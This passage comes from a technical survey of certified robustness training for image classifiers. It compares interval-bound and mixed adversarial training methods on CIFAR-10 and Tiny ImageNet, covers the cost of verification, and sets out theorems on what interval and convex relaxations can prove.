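| CROWN-IBP, Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 92.98% (98.18%) | 53.97% (71.52%) | 33.06% (45.98%) |
| Short schedule, Shi and colleagues, 2021 | – | – | 34.97% (48.94%) |

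The networks differ in size, so the table does not isolate the effect of the training method. The 2018 IBP figure at 8/255 comes from a network trained with an additional adversarial loss, as Zhang and colleagues learned from the IBP researchers. Without that loss, certified accuracy was 27.09%.

Gowal and colleagues also trained the first network with a meaningful certified accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They certified 6.13% of images at a radius of 1/255, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing. Clean accuracy was 15.96%, compared with 51.16% for the same network after ordinary training.

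### Why looser bounds can train better

Training on intervals works surprisingly well, given that they are the loosest of the common bounds. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compares five relaxations by training the same MNIST network with each at radius 0.3. Intervals (IBP) gave a certified accuracy of 86.8%. CROWN, the tightest of the five on an ordinary network, gave 70.2%, and hBox, which is provably tighter than IBP, gave 83.7%.

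On any fixed network, hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies, so the best weights for IBP would score at least as well under hBox. A training algorithm that always found the best weights would therefore never do worse with hBox than with IBP. hBox's shortfall must come from the search for good weights. Jovanović and colleagues point to two properties of the loss that make this search harder.

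CROWN's bounds are not continuous in the network's weights, so a tiny change in a weight can make a bound jump. Consider ReLU(x + w) + 1, where the input x and the trainable weight w both lie between −1 and 1. The true minimum over x is 1 for every w, and IBP finds it. CROWN uses one of two lower limits for an unstable ReLU, depending on which of its input bounds is further from zero. When w is zero or less, CROWN uses the limit 0 and correctly gets 1. When w is just above zero, it switches to the line z = x + w, and the computed minimum drops to w, which is almost 0. Following the slope there means increasing w, although a tiny decrease would restore the bound to 1. Large networks contain many such jumps.

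The other property is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. If the first-layer weights move along a straight line, IBP's bounds change piecewise linearly. Linear relaxations such as CROWN use the ratio u/(u − l), where the upper bound u and the lower bound l both depend on the weights, and later layers combine and multiply these ratios. The result is a ratio of polynomials. In a network with just three layers of weights and 100 neurons per layer, the upper limit on its degree is 60,000, so the loss could have many false peaks and valleys.

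In a more controlled test, Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP by adding slack to the interval at each ReLU. With a constant slack of 1, certified accuracy on the MNIST network was 80.0%. They then made the slack smaller but let it jump as the bounds changed. With few jumps, certified accuracy rose to 81.8%, as expected from tighter bounds. With very many jumps, it fell to 57.0% even though the bounds were still tighter than with constant slack, so discontinuities can outweigh the benefit of tighter bounds.

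They could not measure how much each property contributes in general, and trying to repair one property of a relaxation often damaged another. None of their modified relaxations beat IBP. Zhang and colleagues suggest a different cause. In Wong and Kolter's method, the weights stopped growing as epsilon increased, which may have left the network with too little capacity. Looser bounds don't always give better results, since a version of Wong and Kolter's method, which uses tighter bounds, did better than IBP in 2018 at the small CIFAR-10 radius of 2/255.

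Training with IBP also helps by tightening IBP's own bounds. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines tightness as the radius of the smallest box that contains the true outputs, divided by the radius of the IBP box. A tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact. For two layers with no ReLUs between them, the radius of the smallest box depends on |W₂W₁| and the radius of the IBP box depends on |W₂||W₁|. In the toy network, the two paths from x to y have weights 1 and −1, so |W₂W₁| is 0, |W₂||W₁| is 2, and the tightness is 0. IBP is exact only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign.

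Random starting weights are far from meeting this condition. For two linear layers with 500 neurons between them, the expected tightness is about 0.056, and it falls exponentially with depth. Mao and colleagues proved that, in linear networks that meet certain conditions, a small training step that reduces the extra loss caused by the perturbation does not reduce tightness. Experiments on ReLU networks are consistent with this result. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, an adversarially trained network had a tightness of 0.001, while the same architecture trained with IBP reached 0.803.

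The sign condition also helps explain the loss of accuracy. If two layers together map ten inputs to ten outputs, the combined matrix has 100 signs, but generally only 19 of them can be chosen freely if the IBP bounds are to be exact. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, clean accuracy was 81.2% with adversarial training and 63.0% with IBP. Doubling the width of a seven-layer network raised IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 only slightly, from 55.85% to 56.18%, and adding layers beyond seven worsened the fit to the training images.

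Mao and colleagues also found that robustness does not generally need such tight bounds. Kaulen and colleagues report that the best current methods still use intervals but apply them less strictly. SABR propagates a smaller box inside the permitted region, and MTL-IBP mixes the verified loss with an adversarial one. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) combines the verified loss with guidance from a second, adversarially trained network. The losses in these methods are no longer guaranteed upper bounds, so a sound verifier has to certify the network after training.

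## Newer certified training objectives and what they cost in accuracy

Training on interval bounds alone produces networks that a fast verifier can check, but it restricts the weights more than robustness requires. Since 2023, the leading methods have relied less on interval bounds and more on an attack program. These networks are more accurate, but much of the proof again requires a slow verifier.

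### Mixing attacks with bounds

Computing the worst-case loss exactly takes too long during training, but two losses that are faster to compute bound it. The worst-case loss is at most the verified loss and at least the adversarial loss, which is the ordinary loss on the image that an attack program finds.

adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verified loss

SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs an attack and then draws a small box around the image the attack finds. The box's radius is a fixed fraction of epsilon, and SABR shifts the box if necessary to keep it inside the permitted region. Suppose a pixel has value 0.5, epsilon is 0.1 and the fraction is 0.2. If the attack moves the pixel to 0.6, the small box runs from 0.56 to 0.60. SABR pushes this box through the network with IBP. The interval entering the first layer is a fifth as wide as the full one, so the bounds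 widen much less on the way to the output.

MTL-IBP, from 2024, keeps the full box and mixes the two losses instead:

α × verified loss + (1 − α) × adversarial loss

This is adversarial training when α = 0 and training on interval bounds when α = 1. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes both methods as expressive losses, meaning that a single parameter moves the loss continuously from the lower limit to the upper one.

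The best setting depends heavily on the perturbation radius. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the tuned MTL-IBP networks listed by Kaulen and colleagues use an α of 0.001 or 0.002, and their SABR networks use boxes with 1% to 3% of the full radius. At 8/255, α is between about 0.2 and 0.5, and the boxes have 30% to 50% of the full radius. Even an α of 0.001 matters, because it multiplies the verified loss, which can be very large for a network that has hardly adapted to intervals.

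However, putting too little weight on the bound makes a network much harder to certify. Melis and colleagues gradually lowered α in a related loss on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64 photographs in 200 classes. As α fell, clean accuracy and resistance to attack kept rising, but certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

### Why the final proof is still valid

A mixed loss can be lower than the true worst case. In the earlier classifier, the correct class scores 3h and its rival scores 2h, with h between 1 and 2. The worst case is h = 1, where the loss is 0.31. If the attack stops at h = 1.2, it finds a loss of 0.26, while separate bounds on the two scores give a verified loss of 1.31. With α = 0.01, the mixed loss is 0.27. A low mixed loss therefore proves nothing about the image, and the ln 2 threshold no longer applies.

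The training loss doesn't affect whether a certificate is valid, because training only chooses the weights. The verifier takes the finished weights and computes its own sound bounds over the whole permitted region, without using the training loss. A poor loss can produce a network on which many proofs fail, but it can't make a sound verifier certify a specification that the network violates.

But these networks need a stronger verifier. For the original MTL-IBP network at 2/255, fast linear bounds proved 51.35% of the test images robust, while a complete verifier using branch and bound proved 63.24%, nearly 12 points more. At 8/255, where training gives the interval bound much more weight, the difference was less than one point.

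### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks have higher clean accuracy than certified ones and withstand more attacks, but verifiers can prove very little about them. Two methods from 2026 use such a network as a teacher. The certified network, the student, has the same architecture and learns partly by imitating the teacher, which is known as distillation.

AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, replaces the adversarial loss in MTL-IBP with a measure of disagreement:

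α × verified loss + (1 − α) × KL(teacher on the clean image, student on the attacked image)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two networks give every class the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. The student therefore has a finite target. If the teacher assigns 80% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", the student matches it when its scores for the two classes differ by ln 8, or about 2.1. The usual adversarial loss has no such target, because it keeps falling as the gap between scores grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother to train on.

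De Palma's CC-Dist instead trains the student to match the teacher's features, the values that enter the last layer. It adds this distillation to CC-IBP, which resembles MTL-IBP but mixes score differences instead of losses. Averaged over six runs, distillation raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, clean accuracy rose by 2.6 points and certified accuracy by 1.2. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one point, but the change in certified accuracy was well within the variation between runs.

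The two studies had different results on whether the teacher has to be robust. When De Palma used an ordinary network as the teacher at 2/255, certified accuracy was 62.52%, lower than with no teacher. In AD-CERT at 8/255, an ordinary teacher gave 35.37%, compared with 35.85% for a robust one and 34.80% for CC-IBP with no teacher. So at least part of AD-CERT's gain there may come from the softer targets rather than the teacher's robustness.

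Melis and colleagues also trained AD-CERT and CC-Dist in the same setup at 2/255, where AD-CERT certified 65.20% of images and CC-Dist 59.80%. But De Palma's own CC-Dist networks certify about 64.4%. The two CC-Dist results differ by far more than most new methods improve on old ones, so a comparison can depend mainly on who chose the teacher and the training settings.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

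Every method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, but researchers usually published one result per method, often tuned by hand. A method could look better because its inventors had tuned it for longer or preferred a different balance between the two. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) addressed part of this problem by implementing six certified training methods in one library and tuning them all systematically. They also fixed errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. The certified accuracy of plain IBP at 2/255 rose from 52.85% to 55.99%, and the lead of the newer methods shrank.

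CTBench still reports one point on the trade-off curve for each method, and Kaulen and colleagues found that its tuning often favoured certified accuracy over clean accuracy. They instead compared whole curves by looking for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network beats on one of these scores without doing worse on the other.

Their main experiment covers IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at both radii and on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255. All the networks use CNN7, the field's standard architecture, with five convolutional and two fully connected layers. They ran 300 trials of each method per benchmark, split into three searches with different random seeds. Each trial trained a network with one combination of settings, including the learning rate, the length of the ramp-up, the training radius and the weights of the losses. They used a statistical model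 of the earlier trials to choose the next combination, picking the one most likely to extend the front.

Complete verification of every trial would have taken too much computation, so the search scored each network by the share of images that fast incomplete verifiers could certify. α,β-CROWN later checked selected networks from each front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The fast score is least reliable where branch and bound matters most. Among the MTL-IBP networks on the front at 2/255, its rank correlation with the final score was only 0.33, so the search may have missed some of the best networks.

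Older methods had been badly undertuned. In CTBench, the 2019 method CROWN-IBP had a clean accuracy of 67.60% and a certified accuracy of 57.11% at 2/255. A new search by Kaulen and colleagues found a version with 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy. They ran it without loss fusion, a shortcut that saves computation, and restored the gradual shift from clean loss to verified loss that later researchers had dropped. Plain IBP also improved when training gave more weight to clean loss.

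No single method was best in every setting. At 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, SABR reached the highest clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front, and plain IBP and CROWN-IBP led at the end of the front where clean accuracy was higher.

Certified accuracy at radius 8/255 has barely improved since 2021, when the short training schedule reached 34.97%. The highest figure that Kaulen and colleagues list is 35.74%, for MTL-IBP, and their tuned version of plain IBP reached 35.35%. AD-CERT reached 35.84%, less than a percentage point above the 2021 result, although its clean accuracy is almost five points higher. The methods also perform similarly on MNIST at radius 0.3, where tuned IBP certifies 94.00% of images and MTL-IBP 93.73%.

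This ceiling applies to ReLU networks trained on intervals, not to the task itself. SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network whose design limits how far its output can move, certifies 40.39% of images at 8/255 with a clean accuracy of 54.84%. De Palma cites *On the scalability of certified adversarial robustness with generated data* (Altstidl et al., 2024) as evidence that training on extra, artificial images improves such networks further, so a shortage of training images may be part of the obstacle at this radius. At 2/255, SortNet certifies only 56.94%, well behind the newer interval-based methods.

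Nearly all published results are also somewhat too high. Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings by accuracy on the test images, which are supposed to stand for unseen images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their figures comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing the settings. At 2/255, every front found this way was worse than the one tuned on the test set, and at 8/255 almost all of them were. Part of the difference might come from training on fewer images.

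### The price in clean accuracy

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The "CTBench" rows come from the 2025 benchmark, and the "retuned" rows show the networks that Kaulen and colleagues compared with that benchmark. The CC-Dist figures are averages over six runs. The first row shows CNN7 after ordinary training, as measured for CTBench.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
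|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.27% / – | 91.27% / – | 47.96% / – |
| IBP, CTBench | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| IBP, retuned | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP, CTBench | 67.60% / 57.11% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 28.44% / 22.14% |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR, CTBench | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
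| SABR, retuned | 80.15% / 64.44% | 56.06% / 34.26% | 42.10% / 27.42% |
| MTL-IBP, CTBench | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |
| CC-Dist, 2026 | 81.59% / 64.43% | 55.18% / 35.05% | 43.86% / 27.61% |
| AD-CERT, 2026 | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

At 2/255, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in the table, but its clean accuracy is 12.1 points lower than with ordinary training. CC-Dist loses 9.7 points and certifies slightly fewer images. On Tiny ImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP loses 8.2 points. At 8/255, AD-CERT loses far more, 37.6 points. It misclassifies 46% of unaltered images, compared with 9% for the ordinary network, and almost two thirds of the test images still have no certificate.

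In some cases, distillation has helped less than careful tuning. On Tiny ImageNet, Melis and colleagues found that AD-CERT's certified accuracy was about half a point higher than the CTBench figure for MTL-IBP. The retuned MTL-IBP network, which has no teacher, certifies 2.5 points more than AD-CERT with almost the same clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues disregard differences of up to half a point because retraining with another random seed can change a score by that much. AD-CERT's lead at 2/255 is just above this threshold. CC-Dist's gains in clean accuracy at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet are more reliable because they recur across repeated runs.

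CNN7 is also a modest baseline. On Tiny ImageNet, an adversarially trained PreActResNet18, a deeper architecture with shortcut connections between layers, reached 50.90% clean accuracy, higher than CNN7 reached with ordinary training. But when De Palma used this architecture for certified training with CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, clean accuracy was 74.01%, more than seven points lower than with CNN7. A developer who needs certificates may therefore have to forgo a better architecture and also lose some accuracy on the one they use.

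Accuracy on harder datasets is still low. On ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, CC-Dist certifies 14.12% of images at 1/255, more than twice the 6.13% that IBP achieved in 2018. Its clean accuracy is only 28.62%.

### What it costs to check each version

Judging by its layer sizes, CNN7 has about 17 million weights and 230,000 ReLUs on CIFAR-10, which makes it about an eighth the size of the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. The MTL-IBP front at 2/255 contained ten such networks. Checking all of them on the 10,000 test images took Kaulen and colleagues 1,311 hours, or about 131 hours per network, with one H100 graphics processor per verification run. The whole search for good settings had taken 237 hours.

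Reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut the total to 208 hours, or about 21 hours per network. The shape of the front barely changed, although certified accuracies were somewhat lower. A developer could therefore use the short limit to choose between candidate versions and run the long check only on the one they release. The checks on different images are independent, so more processors would also shorten the wait, though without reducing the computation.

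Networks trained more strictly on intervals are faster to verify. At 2/255, the plain IBP networks needed about 7 seconds per image on average, compared with 47 for MTL-IBP. At 8/255, MTL-IBP needed 12. Distillation makes verification slower. For AD-CERT at 2/255, training took about 7 hours and certification took 73. De Palma estimates that verifying a CC-Dist network at this radius takes 30 hours, compared with 20 for the same network trained without a teacher.

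These times matter more for a network that changes often than for one released once. If a system produced a new MTL-IBP version every day, one processor could not finish verifying even the test images before the next version arrived. Each certificate also covers only images close to one photograph, so certifying the system's answers in use would require a new proof for every photograph it receives. De Palma acknowledges that branch and bound is too slow to do this in real time. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that the field aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images.

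### How much of the loss comes from demanding proof

Adversarially trained networks can help separate the accuracy lost by resisting altered images from the accuracy lost by making that resistance provable. The next table compares CNN7 after ordinary training with the teacher and student in AD-CERT. "Under attack" is the share of images the network still classifies correctly after AutoAttack, a strong standard set of attacks.

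| Benchmark | Ordinary: clean | Teacher: clean | Teacher: under attack | Student: clean | Student: under attack | Student: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% | 72.41% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 73.55% | 41.99% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.78% | 33.16% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

At 2/255, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points, and making the network provable lowers it by another 9.5. By this measure, almost four fifths of the loss comes from making the network provable. On Tiny ImageNet the share is 85%. At 8/255, the two drops are 17.7 and 19.9 points, but the split depends on which adversarially trained network is used for comparison. Another one in Mao and colleagues' benchmark has a clean accuracy of 78.95% and does slightly better under attack. Measured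 against that network, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 12.3 points and making the network provable lowers it by another 25.3.

The student's accuracy under attack is also 2 to 5 points lower than its teacher's, so training for provability seems to reduce actual robustness somewhat. However, the comparison may overstate the teacher's robustness, because a stronger attack might lower its score much further, while the student's score cannot fall below its certified accuracy.

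How much accuracy a network must give up to be certifiable also depends on the verifier. De Palma ran branch and bound on the adversarially trained teachers for the first 500 test images of each dataset, with up to 600 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it certified 1.2% of images for the teacher and 64.4% for the student. The gap was smaller on Tiny ImageNet, with 17.4% for the teacher and 32.6% for the student. The Tiny ImageNet teacher was trained without interval bounds in its loss, and its clean accuracy was 47.18%, less than a percentage point below that from ordinary training.

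The smaller radius probably helped. ℓ1 regularisation probably did too, as it had in the 2018 MNIST experiments. De Palma applied it five times as strongly to this teacher as to the CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255. Stronger verifiers may therefore recover some of the accuracy lost in certified training.

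## What networks provable by simple bounds cannot represent

The accuracy lost in certified training has two possible explanations. Networks that simple methods can bound tightly may be able to compute only some functions, in which case better training cannot recover the loss. Or they may be able to compute almost anything, and the loss comes from limited network size or a poor search for weights. Several theorems since 2019 have helped decide between these explanations by addressing whether at least one network that computes a given function can be bounded tightly by a simple verifier. The choice of network matters because IBP can prove a specification for one network and fail on another that computes the same function, as with the two earlier networks that always output 1.

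### A provable network for every continuous function

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved the main positive result, now known as interval universal approximation, in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*. For any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any error δ above zero, there is a ReLU network whose IBP bounds on every box of inputs in the region are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box. The classical universal approximation theorem covers only single points, which are boxes of zero width.

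The proof cuts the range of f into slices of height δ/2. For each slice, it builds a small network that outputs 1 where f is well above the slice and 0 where f is well below it. The network adds up many bumps, each covering a box on a fine grid, and clips the sum at 1. However loose the bounds on the bumps are, clipping keeps the output between 0 and 1, so no slice can add more than its own height to the error. At most four slices add any error on a given box. In the paper's example, f(x) = −x³ + 3x runs from −2 to 2 for x between −1 and 1. Five slices give IBP bounds of −2 and 1.2, which is within the permitted error of 1.6.

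Suppose the sign of a network's output decides between two classes, and a complete verifier has proved the network robust on a finite set of test images. Around each image, the output stays at least some distance from zero. If δ is smaller than all these distances, then by the theorem there is another network that gives the same answers on these images, so it is equally accurate on them, and IBP alone can prove it robust. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training fails to find such a network, either the architecture was too small or the optimiser was unsuccessful.

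### How large such networks are and how hard they are to find

The theorem gives no practical limit on network size. The number of bumps can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and even cutting each value's range in half gives a grid of 2^3072 cells, a 925-digit number. Much smaller networks may exist for a particular task, but the proof does not show how to find them.

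Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the theorem to most activation functions in use, including sigmoid and tanh. They also showed that no efficient general construction is likely to exist. They considered estimating a network's smallest and largest outputs to within δ, when its inputs and output lie between 0 and 1. This is trivial if δ is at least 1/2, because 1/2 is always a close enough answer, but for any smaller δ it is strictly harder than the NP-complete problems, under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

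As with exact verification, the problem is hard because networks can encode puzzles like 3-SAT. The network's largest output is close to 1 if the puzzle has a solution and close to 0 otherwise, so an estimate with an error below 1/2 distinguishes the two cases. If a fast method could turn any network into a nearly equivalent one with tight interval bounds, running IBP on the new network would solve the estimation problem quickly. So under the same assumption, no such method exists. The argument also applies to any other fast way of computing bounds.

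A developer therefore can't rely on training a network freely and converting it into a provable one afterwards, even if the first network is robust. The theorem doesn't rule out certified training, which only has to succeed on the task at hand, not on every possible network.

### Three points that intervals cannot fully certify

The main negative result uses three points on a line: −2, 0 and 2, with labels −1, 1 and −1. The sign of the network's output is its answer. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier could at best be robust at every radius below 1. The network

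f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

computes 1 − |x| and achieves this. But as in the earlier absolute-value example, IBP doubles the maximum of |x|. For inputs within ε of 0 its lower bound is therefore 1 − 2ε, and the proof fails once ε reaches 1/2.

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that for every ReLU network, of any size or shape, there is some radius below 1 at which IBP cannot prove all three labels.

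Suppose, to the contrary, that IBP succeeded at every radius below 1. The output would be negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right, so by continuity it would be 0 at −1. By the same reasoning, it would be 0 at 1. By the paper's central theorem, if a network gives the same output at two inputs, some interval strictly between them has IBP bounds that include that output. So some interval strictly between −1 and 1 has bounds that include 0. IBP therefore cannot prove that the output is positive there, which contradicts the assumption.

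The loss happens where the network adds numbers. In the example, the two ReLUs output 0 and 1 at x = −1, and 1 and 0 at x = 1, so their sum is 1 both times. IBP keeps only a separate range for each ReLU, so it also allows the pair (1/2, 1/2), which has the same sum. The ranges already include this pair when the inputs run from −1/2 to 1/2, the interval on which the proof failed. Mirman and colleagues check every operation a ReLU network can contain and show that the same thing must happen in every such network.

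The argument relies on ReLU never decreasing. If the absolute value is the activation function, IBP computes its range exactly and proves that 1 − |x| is positive at every radius below 1. But in preliminary experiments, such activation functions did not make training or certification easier.

### Why the two theorems are compatible

A different network for the same three points comes much closer to the limit. Let S(x) be a step that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 between −1.01 and −0.99 and is constant elsewhere. Let T(x) be the same step between 0.99 and 1.01. Two nested ReLUs are enough to build each step:

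S(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 50·ReLU(x + 1.01))

The network 2S(x) − 2T(x) − 1 outputs −1, 1 and −1 at the three points. IBP proves all three labels at every radius below 0.995. At 0.995, the network's true minimum output around 0 is 0.5, but the IBP lower bound is 0, so the proof fails. With steeper steps, the proof first fails at a radius closer to 1, but it still fails.

For any fixed radius below 1, there is a network that IBP can certify at that radius, but no single network can be certified by IBP at every radius below 1. Universal approximation allows an error of δ, and any fixed radius below 1 leaves room for that error. The impossibility theorem covers all radii up to the point where regions with different labels touch, which leaves no room for error.

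Mirman and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation of the accuracy gap in certified training, but it can be only part of the explanation. Benchmarks use a fixed radius, such as 8/255, and the argument applies only if images with different labels are almost as close together as twice that radius.

The paper's limit on networks with one hidden layer is harder to avoid. The points are again 2 apart with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each. At radius α, IBP cannot certify any one-hidden-layer network on 2/α + 5 or more points, with 2/α rounded up. At half the maximum radius, nine points are already too many. As x moves along the line in one direction, a hidden ReLU that switches on stays on, and the output needs more ReLUs each time it turns. The ReLUs' slopes partly cancel in the true output, but IBP adds up the sizes of the slopes, so its bounds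 get looser towards the ends of the row. Robust one-hidden-layer networks exist for any number of points. There are also two-hidden-layer networks, built with steps like S and T, that IBP can certify for any number of points at any fixed radius below 1.

### The larger of two numbers

Intervals are the loosest of the common bounds, so tighter ones might avoid these limits. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) examined single-neuron relaxations, which bound each ReLU using only the range of its own input. The tightest is the triangle relaxation, the earlier linear relaxation that allows any output between the ReLU and the straight line joining its end points. The researchers call an analysis precise if it gives the true minimum and maximum of the network's output on every box of inputs.

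Tighter relaxations help for piecewise linear functions of one input. Intervals can be precise for any such function that only rises or only falls. The triangle relaxation and variants of CROWN can also be precise for convex functions such as |x|. The triangle relaxation leaves more freedom in choosing the network. A convex function with ten bends can be written as 1,024 networks of a standard one-layer form, because each bend's ReLU can face either way. The triangle relaxation is precise for all of them, but the CROWN variants are precise for only one. Training with tighter bounds might therefore find better networks, if someone can solve the optimisation problems that Jovanović and colleagues described.

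With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails on a very simple function. A single ReLU computes the larger of two numbers:

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

Let x and y both lie between 0 and 1, so the true maximum is 1. The ReLU's input z = x − y lies between −1 and 1, and the triangle relaxation limits its output to (z + 1)/2. The bound on the whole network is then

y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2

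which equals 3/2 at x = y = 1. At that corner z is 0 and the ReLU really outputs 0, but the relaxation allows 1/2. The relaxation ignores how the ReLU depends on y. When y is 1, x cannot be larger, so the ReLU must output 0. Plain intervals do even worse, with an upper bound of 2.

Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y) gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation on every input box. Any such network has a small square on the diagonal x = y where each of its ReLUs is always on, always off, or switches exactly on the diagonal. Within that square, a network with a single ReLU has bounds at least as tight, and the only single-ReLU network that computes the maximum is y + ReLU(x − y). On a square with side s, its upper bound is too high by s/2. The exact bounds are easy to find without the relaxation. The maximum never falls as x or y rises, so its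 bounds are its values at the box's lower-left and upper-right corners.

As with the three points, the limitation disappears if a small error is allowed. Triangle bounds are at least as tight as interval bounds, so the 2019 theorem still provides networks that approximate max(x, y) with bounds as close as desired. Exact bounds are also possible on one box chosen in advance. If v is the output of the network above, then 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(v)) clips it to between 0 and 1, and interval bounds give exactly that range on the unit square. But on the smaller square from 0 to 1/2, the triangle relaxation still allows an output of 3/4. Clipping for one box therefore helps little with local robustness, which needs a separate box around every image.

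### Bounding neurons together

Multi-neuron relaxations constrain several values jointly. If x and y are at most 1 and max(x, y) is computed as y + ReLU(x − y), a joint constraint can limit the ReLU's output to at most 1 − y. Adding y then gives an upper bound of exactly 1. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) extends this to the largest of d numbers by comparing them one after another. The number of constraints grows only linearly with d.

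Branch and bound also gives the exact answer. If x is at least y, the output is x, and otherwise it is y, so the output is at most 1 in both cases. But with single-neuron bounds, branch and bound needs 2^(d−1) cases for the largest of d numbers, which is 524,288 for 20 numbers.

Joint constraints don't make a verifier complete, however. Mao and colleagues prove this with a network that has one input t between −1 and 1. Its first layer computes u₁ = ReLU(t + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(t). As t rises, the pair (u₁, u₂) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then turns towards (2, 1). The remaining layers compute

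2|u₁ − 1| + 2|u₂ − 1/2|

which is at least 1 everywhere on this bent path. A convex set that contains both ends of the path must also contain their midpoint (1, 1/2), where the formula gives 0. Any convex relaxation that handles one layer at a time therefore has a lower bound of 0 or less, however many neurons it considers together. Multiplying the last weights by 1,000 multiplies the gap by 1,000. Splitting the problem at t = 0 repairs the bound, because each half of the path is straight.

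Relaxations that span several layers can fail in the same way. If each relaxation covers only a fixed fraction of the network's depth, adding layers that leave their input unchanged can put the two parts of the example too far apart for one relaxation to cover both. A single convex relaxation of the whole network is always exact, but computing it amounts to solving the original problem.

Mao and colleagues also show that clipping can make the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation exact for any network on any one input region. But constructing the clipping layers requires the true minimum and maximum, which the verifier was supposed to find, so the result shows that suitable networks exist without giving a practical way to build them. The relaxation also takes a lot of computation for large networks. Weaker versions are already used in verifiers but are not yet used in certified training.

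### Finite arithmetic

All these theorems assume exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that the impossibility results do not hold for floating-point networks. For any function, even one with jumps, there is a floating-point network whose interval bounds exactly match the minimum and maximum of the function's rounded values on every box of inputs between −1 and 1. This holds even for networks without a non-linear activation function, because rounding makes the arithmetic non-linear.

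The three-point proof needs radii that come ever closer to 1 and an output that passes through 0. It does not carry over to finite precision, where there is a largest radius below 1 and the output can jump from negative to positive between two neighbouring numbers. But the construction is again far too large to use, because it adds up a separate component for every box on which the function reaches a given value. A single 32-bit input has about 2.1 billion possible values between −1 and 1, which form more than 10^18 intervals.

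Finite precision can also invalidate a proof. The network that Baader, Mirman and Vechev used to compute the smaller of two numbers gives wrong answers in floating point when one number is very small. Hwang and colleagues cite work showing that a network with a robustness proof in real arithmetic can be vulnerable to attack when it runs on a computer. Floating-point sums depend on the order of the terms, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. A certificate for software in use has to account for both rounding errors and these differences between machines.

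### Where the lost accuracy can come from

None of these theorems implies a loss of accuracy at a fixed radius if small errors in the bounds are acceptable and the network can be as large as necessary. The limits on three points and on max(x, y) apply only to exact answers. The limit on convex relaxations comes from the verifier, and branch and bound overcomes it, though the computation required can grow exponentially. The remaining restrictions are on the network's depth and size. One hidden layer is not enough for interval bounds, and a fixed architecture such as CNN7 may have no weights that combine high accuracy with tight bounds.

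It is unclear how much of the measured loss comes from network size and how much from training. In the earlier experiment with IBP at radius 2/255, doubling the width of a seven-layer network raised certified accuracy by only a third of a percentage point. Modest increases in size are therefore unlikely to be enough with current training methods. Either the networks need to be much larger, or training fails to find good weights in networks that are already large enough.

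## An architecture that is provable by construction

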